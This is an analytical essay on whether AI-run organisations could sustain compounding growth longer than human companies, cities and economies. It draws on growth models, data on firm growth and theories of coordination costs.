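# How long exponential growth could last in AI systems compared with human organisations

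## Compounding growth and how its duration is measured

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its current size. Savings grow this way when the interest earns interest. So does a company, as long as it can reinvest its profits in staff and equipment that bring in profits at the same rate. Companies seldom manage this for long. One common explanation is that the effort and loss involved in coordinating people's work may rise faster than the number of people.

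A company can run one AI model as many separate copies with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and these copies may need less managing than people, who have private aims and knowledge they cannot easily pass on. Some writers conclude that an AI-run organisation (one whose workers and managers are AI systems) would keep compounding long after a human organisation had slowed down. Others expect groups of AIs to have coordination problems of their own, or expect growth to end for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power, stronger rivals or new laws. Comparing these views requires defining "long" and specifying what is growing.

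### Reinvestment and the shapes of growth

Compounding comes from reinvestment. An organisation first uses its output for upkeep, and can use whatever remains to add more of what produces that output. If the surplus always adds 10% a year, the organisation doubles in size in a little over seven years. This doubling time is the same whether it is growing from 10 people to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

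The growth rate can change over time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) classifies the possibilities using an equation in which a quantity's speed of growth is proportional to some power of its current size. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth. With a power between 0 and 1, the quantity still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With a power above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and the quantity tends to infinity as it nears a definite date.

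Ord illustrates that last case with a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and run on those computers themselves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, the calculated speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and he argues that even growth that heads towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to get than the equation suggests. Each turn of a feedback loop takes time, and if that time has a minimum, growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at any date. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing faster than exponentially, but it stays finite if the pattern continues.

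Growth with a ceiling usually follows an S-curve. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity rises towards the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of its initial value. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved and only one doubling remains. The early part of the curve is therefore very close to an exponential, and an observer there can easily misjudge where the ceiling lies.

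A fitted curve can also put the end of exponential growth too early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that it had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. They did not offer this as a forecast, and they said that the data alone could not rule out either an S-curve or an exponential. But a logistic curve can double only once after its turning point, and horizons have since doubled several times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of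 tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

A second idea in the same paper has held up better. Ge and colleagues show that several S-curves multiplied together can look like one long exponential if each new technology takes off as the previous one levels out. They suggest that the first curve came from larger models and the next from training in step-by-step reasoning. On this view, growth lasts as long as new curves keep arriving, and nobody can tell from a single curve when they will stop.

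### Years and doublings

A growth phase is a period in which a quantity keeps multiplying at a roughly constant or rising rate. Its length can be measured in calendar time or in doublings, and the two measures can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. National economies have lately doubled about every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that rate, an economy doubles just over three times in a century, growing about tenfold. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months doubles ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. The economy's growth phase is longer in calendar time, even though it contains fewer doublings.

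Counting doublings is useful because most limits on growth are limits on size. An organisation with 0.1% of its market can double only about ten times before it has the whole market, since ten doublings multiply its size by 1,024. From a 1% share it can double fewer than seven times, and from 10% just over three. Better management changes how soon the organisation reaches the limit, but not how many doublings it takes. A growing market adds few doublings. If the market expands by 5% a year and the organisation doubles every two years, it goes through between eleven and twelve doublings in 23 years, instead of ten in 20.

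So faster growth towards a fixed ceiling means fewer years of growth. An AI-run company that grew five times as fast as a human rival in the same market would reach the ceiling in a fifth of the time, after the same number of doublings. The human company would have grown for more years, but the number of doublings is the more relevant measure. Forethought considers a more extreme case, a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the others stood still, nine doublings would take the company to $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. That would take nine years at one doubling a year, or nine months at one a month.

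### A simple model of coordination and duration

The link between coordination and duration is easiest to see in a small model. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

The model assumes that an organisation's output is proportional to N^γ, where N is its size and γ is the scale exponent. At γ = 1, doubling the organisation's size doubles its output. At γ = 0.9, doubling its size raises output by only 87%, so each added unit contributes less than the one before. Above 1, each added unit contributes more. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, prove that output must take this form if a given percentage change in size has the same percentage effect on output whatever the organisation's size. The model therefore relies on this strong assumption.

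If an organisation uses its output to grow, each year it gains aN^γ and loses dN to upkeep, where a and d are constants. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) derived this equation for cities in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* by splitting a city's resources between maintaining its present inhabitants and adding new ones. They thought their conclusions very likely applied to companies too.

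Take a = 20%, d = 10% and γ = 0.9, and start from N = 1. In the first year the organisation adds 20% and loses 10%, for net growth of 10%. After five doublings its output per unit of size has fallen to 71% of the original, so it adds about 14%, loses 10% and grows by 4%. After ten doublings output per unit has halved. Gains and losses are then equal, and growth stops. In general the ceiling is

N = (a/d)^(1/(1−γ)).

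The organisation approaches this ceiling ever more slowly. The first doubling takes about seven and a half years and the ninth takes 66.

Small changes in γ move the ceiling a very long way, as these values for a/d = 2 show.

| Scale exponent γ | Extra output when size doubles | Doublings until the growth rate has halved | Doublings to the ceiling | Ceiling as a multiple of starting size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
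| 0.8 | 74% | about 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 87% | about 4 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 93% | about 8 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 0.99 | 99% | about 42 | 100 | about 10^30 |

This cause no longer stops growth when γ is 1 or more. If γ is exactly 1, the organisation grows at the constant rate a − d. If γ is above 1, growth speeds up, provided the organisation starts large enough to cover its upkeep. Bettencourt and colleagues add that the resources behind such growth are limited in practice, so something else ends it before the curve reaches its vertical asymptote.

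The table suggests that the threshold at 1, which gets most of the attention in discussions of AI, matters less than it seems to. Going from one person to the entire human population takes about 33 doublings, and an exponent of 0.97 already allows that many. An AI-run organisation would only need to make coordination costs small enough for some other limit to come first, not eliminate them.

The shape of a slowdown can also help indicate its cause. The growth rate falls to half its original value one doubling below the ceiling on a logistic curve, but about six doublings below it in the coordination model with γ = 0.9. Coordination costs should therefore produce a long, gradual slowdown, whereas a full market or a fixed stock of some input would tend to stop growth more abruptly. Real organisations can face both kinds of limit at once.

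The ceiling also depends on the constant a. At γ = 0.9, a lasting 1% improvement in a raises the ceiling by about 10%, so an organisation that keeps getting more productive can keep growing despite its coordination costs. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) similarly distinguishes competence, which raises output at every size, from coordination, which governs how output changes with size. For large firms, its measure of coordination corresponds to γ. In the paper's worked example, however, greater competence does not make firms bigger, because competition favours the size with the highest output per worker, and competence does not change that size. The growth model, by contrast, lets an organisation expand for as long as it can cover its upkeep, even when a smaller one would be more efficient.

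The model's weakest point is probably that it uses a single exponent at all sizes. City data cover three or four orders of magnitude, or roughly 10 to 13 doublings, and Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn acknowledge that within this range N log N often fits as well as N raised to a power slightly above 1. The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence about the next twenty doublings, where the two formulas give very different results. Growth at a speed proportional to a power of N above 1 becomes infinite in finite time, while growth proportional to N log N is faster than exponential but, as Ord shows, never does.

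### What is growing

Talk of "AI growth" can refer to a model's ability, the number of copies, an AI-run organisation, the AI industry or the whole economy.

Ability is the hardest to count because it has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Ord points out that the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI in general has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so test scores cannot settle whether progress is exponential or stalling. The time horizon is measured in hours, which can double, but doubling the horizon does not mean doubling the ability. In Ord's view, even an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

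The number of AI copies is easy to count, and it depends on computing power and on how efficiently the software uses it. Developers can use an efficiency gain to run more copies or to make each copy faster or more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain, or about twenty doublings, might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Counting copies would capture only about ten of those twenty doublings.

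An AI-run organisation's growth can be measured in revenue, capital or market share. Running more copies of the AI doesn't guarantee growth in any of these, because customers have to want the extra output. The AI industry can keep growing after any one organisation in it has stopped, because rivals can take over. For the same reason, rapid growth of the industry is poor evidence that its members have escaped coordination costs. The industry can grow faster than the economy only until it makes up most of it. If it starts at 1% of output, its share can double fewer than seven times. The economy as a whole has no larger market to expand into, and its growth depends on every essential input.

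### The question and four answers

Suppose a human organisation and an AI-run organisation start at the same size in the same market. Would the AI-run one double in size more times before its growth phase ended? How many years would that phase last, and what would end it? The same questions apply to the number of copies of an AI system, the industry and the economy, and the answers may differ.

Four views compete:

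- AI-run organisations escape coordination costs: Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that copies with shared aims and knowledge would let firms grow far larger than today's, though he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.
- Research improves itself: Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems which take over AI research could improve their successors fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries.
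- AIs have coordination limits of their own: Imas and colleagues describe severe friction in present-day teams of AI agents, and they treat it as an open empirical matter whether AI will ever reach the point where larger organisations always produce more per worker.
- Scarce inputs end the growth first: however well AIs coordinate, they need chips, energy, data and time for experiments, and growth slows to the pace of whichever of these is hardest to multiply.

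## How long companies, cities and economies have kept growing

Companies seldom grow fast for more than a few years. In US data from the second half of the twentieth century, nine in ten listed companies doubled their sales fewer than two and a half times in a decade. Cities and whole economies usually grow more slowly but have often kept growing for much longer. The difficulty of coordinating larger organisations could explain why companies' growth doesn't last as long, but so could several other causes.

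### How often companies keep growing fast

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covers US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. Among those that survived for ten years, the median company's sales grew by 10.2% a year. A tenth grew by more than 18% a year, or 2.4 doublings over the decade, and the top 2% grew by at least 27.6%, or 3.5 doublings. These figures include inflation, which averaged 4% a year and accounts for more than half a doubling per decade.

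To find out whether fast growth lasts, Chan and his co-authors counted the companies that beat the median growth rate every year. If each year were a coin toss, about 3.1% of companies would do this for five years in a row and 0.1% for ten.

| Measure of growth | Beat the median five years running | Beat the median ten years running |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income | 3.6% | 0.3% |
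| Net profit | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Fast sales growth does persist, although only 11 of 1,265 surviving companies sustained it for ten years. Companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for five years had a 13.7% chance of beating it for another five, more than four times the rate expected by chance. Streaks of profit growth were about as common as expected by chance.

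The test is strict in that a single bad year disqualifies a company. Microsoft failed the ten-year profit test because it narrowly missed the median in 1994. When Chan and colleagues allowed two bad years in ten, 10% of companies passed the sales test, compared with 4.4% expected by chance. They also measured growth per share, as an investor would, which understates the growth of a company that issues new shares to expand. Counting only surviving companies biases the results upward.

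Later figures are similar. McKinsey's *The ten rules of growth* reports that one company in eight grew by more than 10% a year in the decade before COVID-19. Of the companies in the top quarter for growth between 2009 and 2014, a third kept up that rate for the next five years. Small companies can grow faster. MOI Global's *A World of Accelerating Growth* (2022) cites a study of the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value, in which 18.1% of those starting with sales under $325 million grew by more than 20% a year for ten years, or more than 2.6 doublings. That share is probably too high for small companies in general, since few become valuable enough to be included in such a sample.

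Growth slows as companies get bigger. Mauboussin and Callahan (2021), in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, sorted US companies by starting sales and measured their growth between 1984 and 2020. Over ten years, the median company with sales under $1 billion grew by 7.8% a year, a rate that doubles sales in about nine years. The median was 3.6% for companies with sales of $10–25 billion and 2.2%, which doubles sales in 32 years, for those above $100 billion.

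Very fast growth from a large base is rarer still. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) covers more than 16,400 five-year periods in which a US public company started with sales of at least $6.5 billion in today's money. None of these companies' sales grew by 72.7% a year, which would be about four doublings over the five years. Some companies with sales of $2–5 billion have grown faster than that, but most of the 25 fastest in this group grew mainly through mergers and acquisitions (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*). AOL's sales rose by 103% a year between 1997 and 2001 because it merged with Time Warner, which had more than five times its sales. Growth through a merger isn't compounding in the sense used here, because the added size already existed in another organisation.

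Amazon is one of the few companies that grew fast for decades. Its sales were $148 million in 1997, $136 billion in 2016 and $514 billion in 2022. Sales doubled almost ten times in the first 19 years, or once every 1.9 years, and almost twice in the next six, or once every 3.1 years. In 2017 an analyst forecast that Amazon would grow by 16% a year and reach about $517 billion in 2025. Mauboussin and Callahan note that no company with sales above $100 billion had ever grown that fast for that long. Amazon reached roughly that level about three years early, so past growth records help show what is likely but don't set a hard limit.

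### Company deaths and the average growth curve

Many companies stop growing because they cease to exist as separate organisations. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that about half of any group disappears within ten years, whatever the companies' ages. A company growing by 18% a year would therefore have roughly an even chance of doubling 2.4 times before it disappeared.

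Only 8% of these exits were bankruptcies or liquidations, while 45% were mergers or acquisitions, after which a business can keep growing inside the company that bought it. The death rate also stays steady as companies age, which is some evidence against the idea that they become harder to run over time, since older companies should then disappear faster. It is weaker evidence about coordination costs, which depend more on size than on age.

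On average, companies' growth slows in a regular way as they get larger. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) analyses the accounts of 31,553 companies on US markets and 3,160 on Chinese ones. In the US, a company's net income rises with its assets to the power 0.85. A company with twice the assets therefore earns only about 80% more, so it has less to reinvest per dollar of assets.

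They derived a growth curve from this relation and checked it against the data. A typical US company's assets grow roughly in proportion to the sixth power of its age, where age is inferred from the company's size, not its founding date. This is slower than exponential growth because each doubling takes about 13% longer than the one before. Assets double in about 15 months at age 10, but take more than six years to double at age 50.

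Unlike the coordination model in the previous section, this curve has no maximum size, and Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of one. The growth rate halves about every six doublings but never reaches zero. They also found the market as a whole grows exponentially even though the typical company does not, probably because new companies keep replacing old ones.

### Cities

Cities outlive the companies in them and have no single management. Bettencourt and colleagues found in 2007 that measures of a city's wealth and innovation rise with its population to the power of about 1.2, so a city with twice the people produces about 15% more per head. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, companies grow ever more slowly, while cities in theory grow faster than exponentially.

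Actual cities have not kept this up. New York, within its present boundaries, doubled 6.6 times between 1800 and 1950, from about 80,000 people to 7.9 million, but has grown by only about a tenth since. The exponent comes from comparing large and small cities at a single point in time, so it does not show that any one city becomes more productive by growing. People may instead move to cities that were already productive.

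Even so, large cities make it hard to argue that having more people is enough by itself to reduce output, so companies must differ from cities in some other way. One difference is that a company's managers have to coordinate its employees' work. Another is that a company can lose its customers to a rival much faster than a city can lose its residents.

### The world economy

The world economy has the longest growth record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He tried two models. The simpler one adds the curves together and needs an extra curve to bridge the gap between farming and industry. His preferred model lets a new way of producing things either displace the old one or complement it, and needs only three curves.

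| Growth phase | Doubling time, preferred model | Doublings | Doubling time, simple sum | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 230,000 years | 8.7 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | 860 years | 7.5 |
| Bridge | none | none | 58 years | 3.2 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | over 9.2 by 2000 | 15 years | over 6.3 by 2000 |

The hunting phase lasted nearly 300 times as long as the farming phase, but the economy doubled almost the same number of times in each. Both phases ended because a faster way of producing things took over, not because growth had slowed. Hanson suggests that such a change may only have been possible once the economy had reached a certain size.

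Two completed phases are a very small sample, and the early output figures are inferred from rough population estimates. The preferred model implied that the doubling time of world output, then about 15 years, would keep falling towards 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

Roodman fits the same kind of history with one accelerating curve instead of separate phases. In his model, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from the curve. Taken literally, the curve reaches infinite output, at a median date of 2047. Roodman does not expect that to happen, but he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries.

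Those two centuries are the main difficulty for his model. US output per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. That makes nearly five doublings in 200 years, a very long growth phase in calendar time but with less than half as many doublings as Amazon's. Output per unit of labour and capital combined, one measure of productivity, may not even have grown exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that across countries and periods it rises by a constant amount, not a constant percentage. If so, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

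### Why companies slow down

A company whose growth slows may have become too hard to coordinate. It may also have run short of customers, met stronger rivals, kept an ageing product too long, or stopped being lucky.

Luck probably accounts for much of companies' fast growth. Any group of companies picked for fast growth will include many that had a few good years by chance, and their growth will tend to fall back afterwards even if nothing about them has changed. The profit streaks that Chan and colleagues counted fit this explanation well, though profits are erratic enough to hide some real persistence. But luck does not explain why fast sales growth persists, or why big companies grow more slowly than small ones.

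The evidence for limited demand comes from comparing decades. Mauboussin and Callahan found that companies with sales of $2–5 billion in constant dollars grew by an average of 7.5% a year after inflation in five-year periods starting in the 1960s, and by 2.4% in periods starting in the 2010s. US economic growth fell from 4.5% to 2.4% between the same decades. The companies were of similar size in both decades, so difficulties that depend on size cannot easily explain the slowdown.

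Competition is a likely reason sales growth lasts longer than profit growth. Chan and his co-authors argue that rivals compete away unusually high profits, while a company can always raise its sales by cutting prices. The gap was widest among large companies, of which 7.5% beat the median for sales growth five years running but only 2.2% did so for profit growth. For small companies the figures were 5.2% and 3.2%. But coordination costs would produce much the same pattern, because they too would reduce the profit on each sale as a company grew.

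Ageing products are the clearest explanation when a company shrinks. Revenue at BlackBerry, the phone maker, fell by an average of 26.7% a year in the decade to February 2021, or about 95% in total. A company should become easier to coordinate as it shrinks, so difficulty coordinating is a poor explanation for such a long decline. Mauboussin and Callahan found that growth rates vary most in healthcare and technology, where companies depend heavily on assets such as software and drug formulas. These assets are cheap to copy but can lose most of their value when something better appears.

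The best evidence for coordination costs in these data is that growth slows in similar ways across countries and industries. The exponent linking income to assets is 0.85 in the US and 0.83 in China, although the two markets have very different histories. *Scaling behavior in economics*, a 1997 study of US manufacturers, found that the statistics of company growth are similar in industries with quite different products. A cause common to all large organisations would explain this more naturally than the fortunes of particular products would. But growth rates still vary by industry. In Mauboussin and Callahan's data, companies that started with sales of $1–5 billion had a median ten-year growth rate of 7.7% a year in healthcare and 5.1% in manufacturing. Competition could also explain the similarities, because it is found nearly everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether competition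 or companies' internal structure produces the exponent.

The shape of the slowdown does not show whether coordination or full markets cause it either. Companies slow gradually on average, as the coordination model predicts, but the average would also be gradual if full markets stopped each company suddenly at a different size. The growth of any single company is usually too erratic to show whether it slowed gradually or suddenly.

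A better test would compare companies that sell the same product to the same customers but organise their people differently. Growth records don't allow that comparison, so evidence that coordination costs slow growth has to come mainly from inside organisations. The other causes also matter for AI, because an AI-run company with no coordination costs could still run out of customers, lose them to rivals or be left with an obsolete product.

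## Why coordination costs rise as human organisations grow

If a firm could organise any amount of work as cheaply as a little, the hope of monopoly profits would push it to expand without limit, as the economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1933. No firm has taken over the economy, so economists have looked for costs that rise with size.

### Why one firm does not do everything

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate people's work. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

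Coase thought that a firm expands until organising one more transaction costs as much inside the firm as on the market or inside another firm. He gave three reasons why firms reach that point before one of them carries out all production. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last. Managers may make more mistakes about where people and equipment are most useful. Inputs may also become more expensive, for example because some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. He expected the first two problems to get worse as a firm's work became more varied and spread over more places, and as prices changed more often.

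Coase's limit depends on the cost of organising work inside a firm relative to the cost of using the market, so cheaper coordination doesn't always produce larger firms. He expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms by making it easier to organise work at a distance, but said the telephone would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using the market by more. He also noted that a firm with rising costs in one product can expand into another, so those costs don't cap the size of the whole firm.

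### Links between people

Coase said little about why organising gets harder. The simplest explanation is that the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes this growth as exponential, but it is quadratic, so doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

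That is still fast enough to overwhelm a group in which everyone has to talk to everyone else. Suppose communicating with each colleague takes up 1% of a person's working time. In a group of 50, people spend about half their time communicating, and a 51st member adds nothing to total output, while in a group of 101, communication would take up all of everyone's time.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, applied this formula to programming in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers create more links, and the people who already understand the project have to stop work to train them. The training eventually ends, but the extra links last as long as the newcomers stay. Brooks admitted that the law oversimplifies, and he didn't apply it to work such as picking cotton,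 where workers hardly need to talk to each other.

### Layers of management

Few large organisations let everyone talk to everyone. If a hundred people form a hierarchy in which each person deals only with a boss and subordinates, they need 99 links. But messages then have to pass through several people. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that each handover loses part of what the top manager intended, and that these losses compound. If 90% survives each handover, 59% is left after five.

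Small differences in this percentage have a very large effect on firm size. Suppose, for example, that every manager has ten subordinates, and that a worker who did exactly what the top manager intended would produce twice what he or she costs, including a share of the managers' pay. If 90% of the intention survives each handover, the most profitable firm has about a million workers, six handovers below the top. If 80% survives, it has about a hundred.

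Williamson's formula also gives a value for the scale exponent γ, the power of size with which output rises. If a fraction α survives each handover and each manager has s subordinates, then

γ = 1 + ln α / ln s.

With ten subordinates per manager, an α of 80% gives a γ of about 0.90, 90% gives 0.95 and 98% gives 0.99. In the growth model used earlier, if gains start at twice upkeep, growth reaches its ceiling after about 10, 22 and 114 doublings, respectively.

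Giving each manager more subordinates would remove some layers. An organisation with a hundred workers needs two handovers between top and bottom if each manager has ten subordinates, and three if each has five. But a manager with more subordinates has less time for each, so more may go wrong at every handover. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models this choice as a trade-off between managers' wages and delays in reaching decisions, and finds that managers lower down should usually have more subordinates than those at the top.

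For evidence that messages degrade like this, Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. After eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's version, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) cites more recent experiments with the same pattern. But managers, unlike the people in these chains, can ask questions, put instructions in writing and send the same document to every level at once.

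Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nobody lies or shirks. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and gets worse answers. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight out of ten runs. But there was no collapse in an earlier version, in which the answers got worse only in proportion to the questions. Collapse appeared once they assumed a steeper relationship, so the simulation is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

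Calvo and Wellisz (1978) also challenged Williamson, showing that if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching, the number of layers doesn't limit a firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that later work refuted this mathematically. Even if Calvo and Wellisz's result holds, it concerns only effort, since surprise inspections may stop people shirking but don't help someone who is working hard on a garbled instruction.

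### Specialisation against coordination

The mechanisms so far explain why adding people becomes less useful, but not why organisations add them. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) models both the benefit of adding people and the cost of coordinating them. In the model, a product requires many tasks, which a team of n people divides equally. Each person in a larger team has fewer tasks to learn and can become better at them, so output per person rises with n. If coordination were free, the best team would include everyone in the market.

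Against this they set a coordination cost per person, C(n), which also rises with team size. People have more reason to shirk when their share of the output is smaller. Anyone whose task is essential can hold up the others to demand better terms, and mistakes and misleading information become more likely as the number of specialists grows. If B(H, n) is output per person before these costs, where H is the general knowledge available, each person's net output is

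y = B(H, n) − C(n).

The best team size is the point at which one more member would raise the benefits of specialisation by exactly as much as the costs of coordination. For example, children's doctors would learn more if each treated a single disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Becker and Murphy observe that doctors do specialise in childhood cancers and liver diseases, which take more knowledge to detect and treat.

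Becker and Murphy assume that knowledge makes specialisation more valuable, so the best team size should grow as knowledge accumulates, even if coordination gets no easier. They point out that probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American ones in recent years. The limit that coordination costs set on team size may therefore keep rising for as long as people keep learning. However, the model isn't strictly about the size of firms, because a "team" can include separate companies that trade with each other, such as General Motors and the firms that supply its car doors.

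### A limit on speed

Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) is mainly about how fast a firm can grow, rather than how large it can get. According to Mahoney's summary in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (2009), managers become an effective team only by working together in a particular firm, so a firm can't hire people who already have that experience. Its existing managers have to choose and train the new ones, which takes time away from running the business. If the firm expands faster than people can gain the experience, it becomes less efficient. Once the newcomers have settled in, the managers have time to plan the next expansion.

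The need for experienced managers to train new ones limits an organisation's growth rate at any one time but doesn't set a maximum size. If each experienced manager can train one newcomer in two years, the management team can double every two years whatever its size. The other mechanisms slow growth as the organisation gets bigger, and can stop it.

Without Penrose's limit on how fast it can grow, an organisation would reach its maximum size in fewer years, but after the same number of doublings. Easier communication or better-aligned aims would raise that maximum, allowing more doublings.

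Penrose's argument also implies that a firm that has grown fast should slow down in the next period, because its experienced managers are overstretched. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* sets out this prediction for Japanese firms in the United States. The US records of sales growth are hard to reconcile with a strong version of it, since companies that had grown fast for five years were unusually likely to go on doing so. These companies may have kept to a pace their managers could handle, or trained new managers unusually quickly. A slowdown lasting a year or two could also be hard to see in five-year records.

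### Three groups of costs

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists other explanations for why firms stop growing, including bureaucracy, the difficulty of transferring knowledge and the cost of maintaining many capabilities. Most of these costs fall into three groups.

| Group | Main sources of the cost | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | Shirking, hold-ups, the need to monitor people | A higher ceiling on size |
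| Limited attention and communication | Too many links, garbled messages, misplaced resources | A higher ceiling on size |
| Slow hiring and training | Newcomers need time, experience and teachers | Faster growth towards the same ceiling |

In the principal–agent problem, someone acting for another person has different goals and knows things the other person doesn't, so the problem falls under conflicting aims. Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, falls partly under communication and partly under training. Imas and colleagues divide the causes similarly, into finite attention, tacit knowledge and private career concerns. Coase's rising input prices don't fit any of the groups, because a firm could face them even if it coordinated perfectly.

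Shared aims may lower coordination costs but leave communication problems in place. Becker and Murphy argue that family members who care about each other can divide their work extensively because they are less tempted to shirk. But they also discuss honeybees, whose division of labour still depends on the layout of the colony and on how hard it is to communicate where food is. Williamson likewise expected managers to lose control through garbled messages even if their subordinates fully shared their aims.

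### How organisations reduce the costs

Dividing an organisation into units cuts the number of links without adding many layers. A hundred people in ten groups of ten need 450 links within the groups and 45 between the group leaders, a tenth of the 4,950 needed to link every pair of people. Du Pont and General Motors did something similar in the 1920s, when they set up divisions that ran their own products and left only the largest decisions to head office. This works best when the divisions have little to do with each other. If each one's work constantly affects the rest, the missing links lead to mistakes.

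Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a different account of what managers do. In his model, production workers deal with common problems and pass unusual ones up to people who know more. Suppose a worker meets 100 problems a month and can solve 90 of them. An expert with time for 100 problems a month can then serve ten workers. If the expert also solves 90% of those problems, a more senior expert with the same amount of time can serve ten experts, and so a hundred workers.

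In Williamson's model, managers pass every instruction through every layer, so each layer makes all of the organisation's work worse. But in Garicano's hierarchy, only one problem in a hundred reaches the senior expert, and most work never depends on a long chain of messages. A knowledge hierarchy like this could therefore grow much larger before handovers became a serious problem. It would still struggle if conditions changed so quickly that unusual problems became common.

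Standard procedures save communication in much the same way. A manager can write a rule once instead of giving the same instruction repeatedly, and people who follow it can predict what their colleagues will do. Procedures save less when circumstances change often, because someone has to notice that the rule no longer fits and tell everyone.

Organisations can also recover information lost as messages pass through a hierarchy. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates three ways of doing this in hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels: a second chain of command, mentoring, and stronger ties between managers and their immediate subordinates. If two chains each independently lose a tenth of every message at each handover, and the people at each level can combine the two versions, only 1% is lost per handover and about 95% survives five. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's claim that nothing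 systematically makes up for losses in a hierarchy seems too strong. However, recovering information takes people's time, and a second chain can't correct a mistake that both chains make.

Information technology has mixed effects on how much workers depend on managers. In Garicano's model, easier access to knowledge lets workers solve more problems themselves, while easier communication encourages them to ask a manager. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) reports both patterns among American and European manufacturers. Software that gave people better information was associated with more independence and more subordinates per manager, but internal networks were associated with less independence.

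### Tests of team size and productivity

Experiments can separate reduced effort from poor coordination, at least for simple tasks. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked people to shout as loudly as they could, alone or in groups. In groups of six, each person produced 36% as much sound as when shouting alone. When people shouted alone but believed five others were shouting with them, they produced 74%. About a quarter of the potential output was lost because people tried less hard, and more than a third because their shouts were badly timed or interfered with one another. Shouting involves no planning or specialised knowledge, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of the losses in a company, but the experiment shows that both kinds of loss can occur in the same small group.

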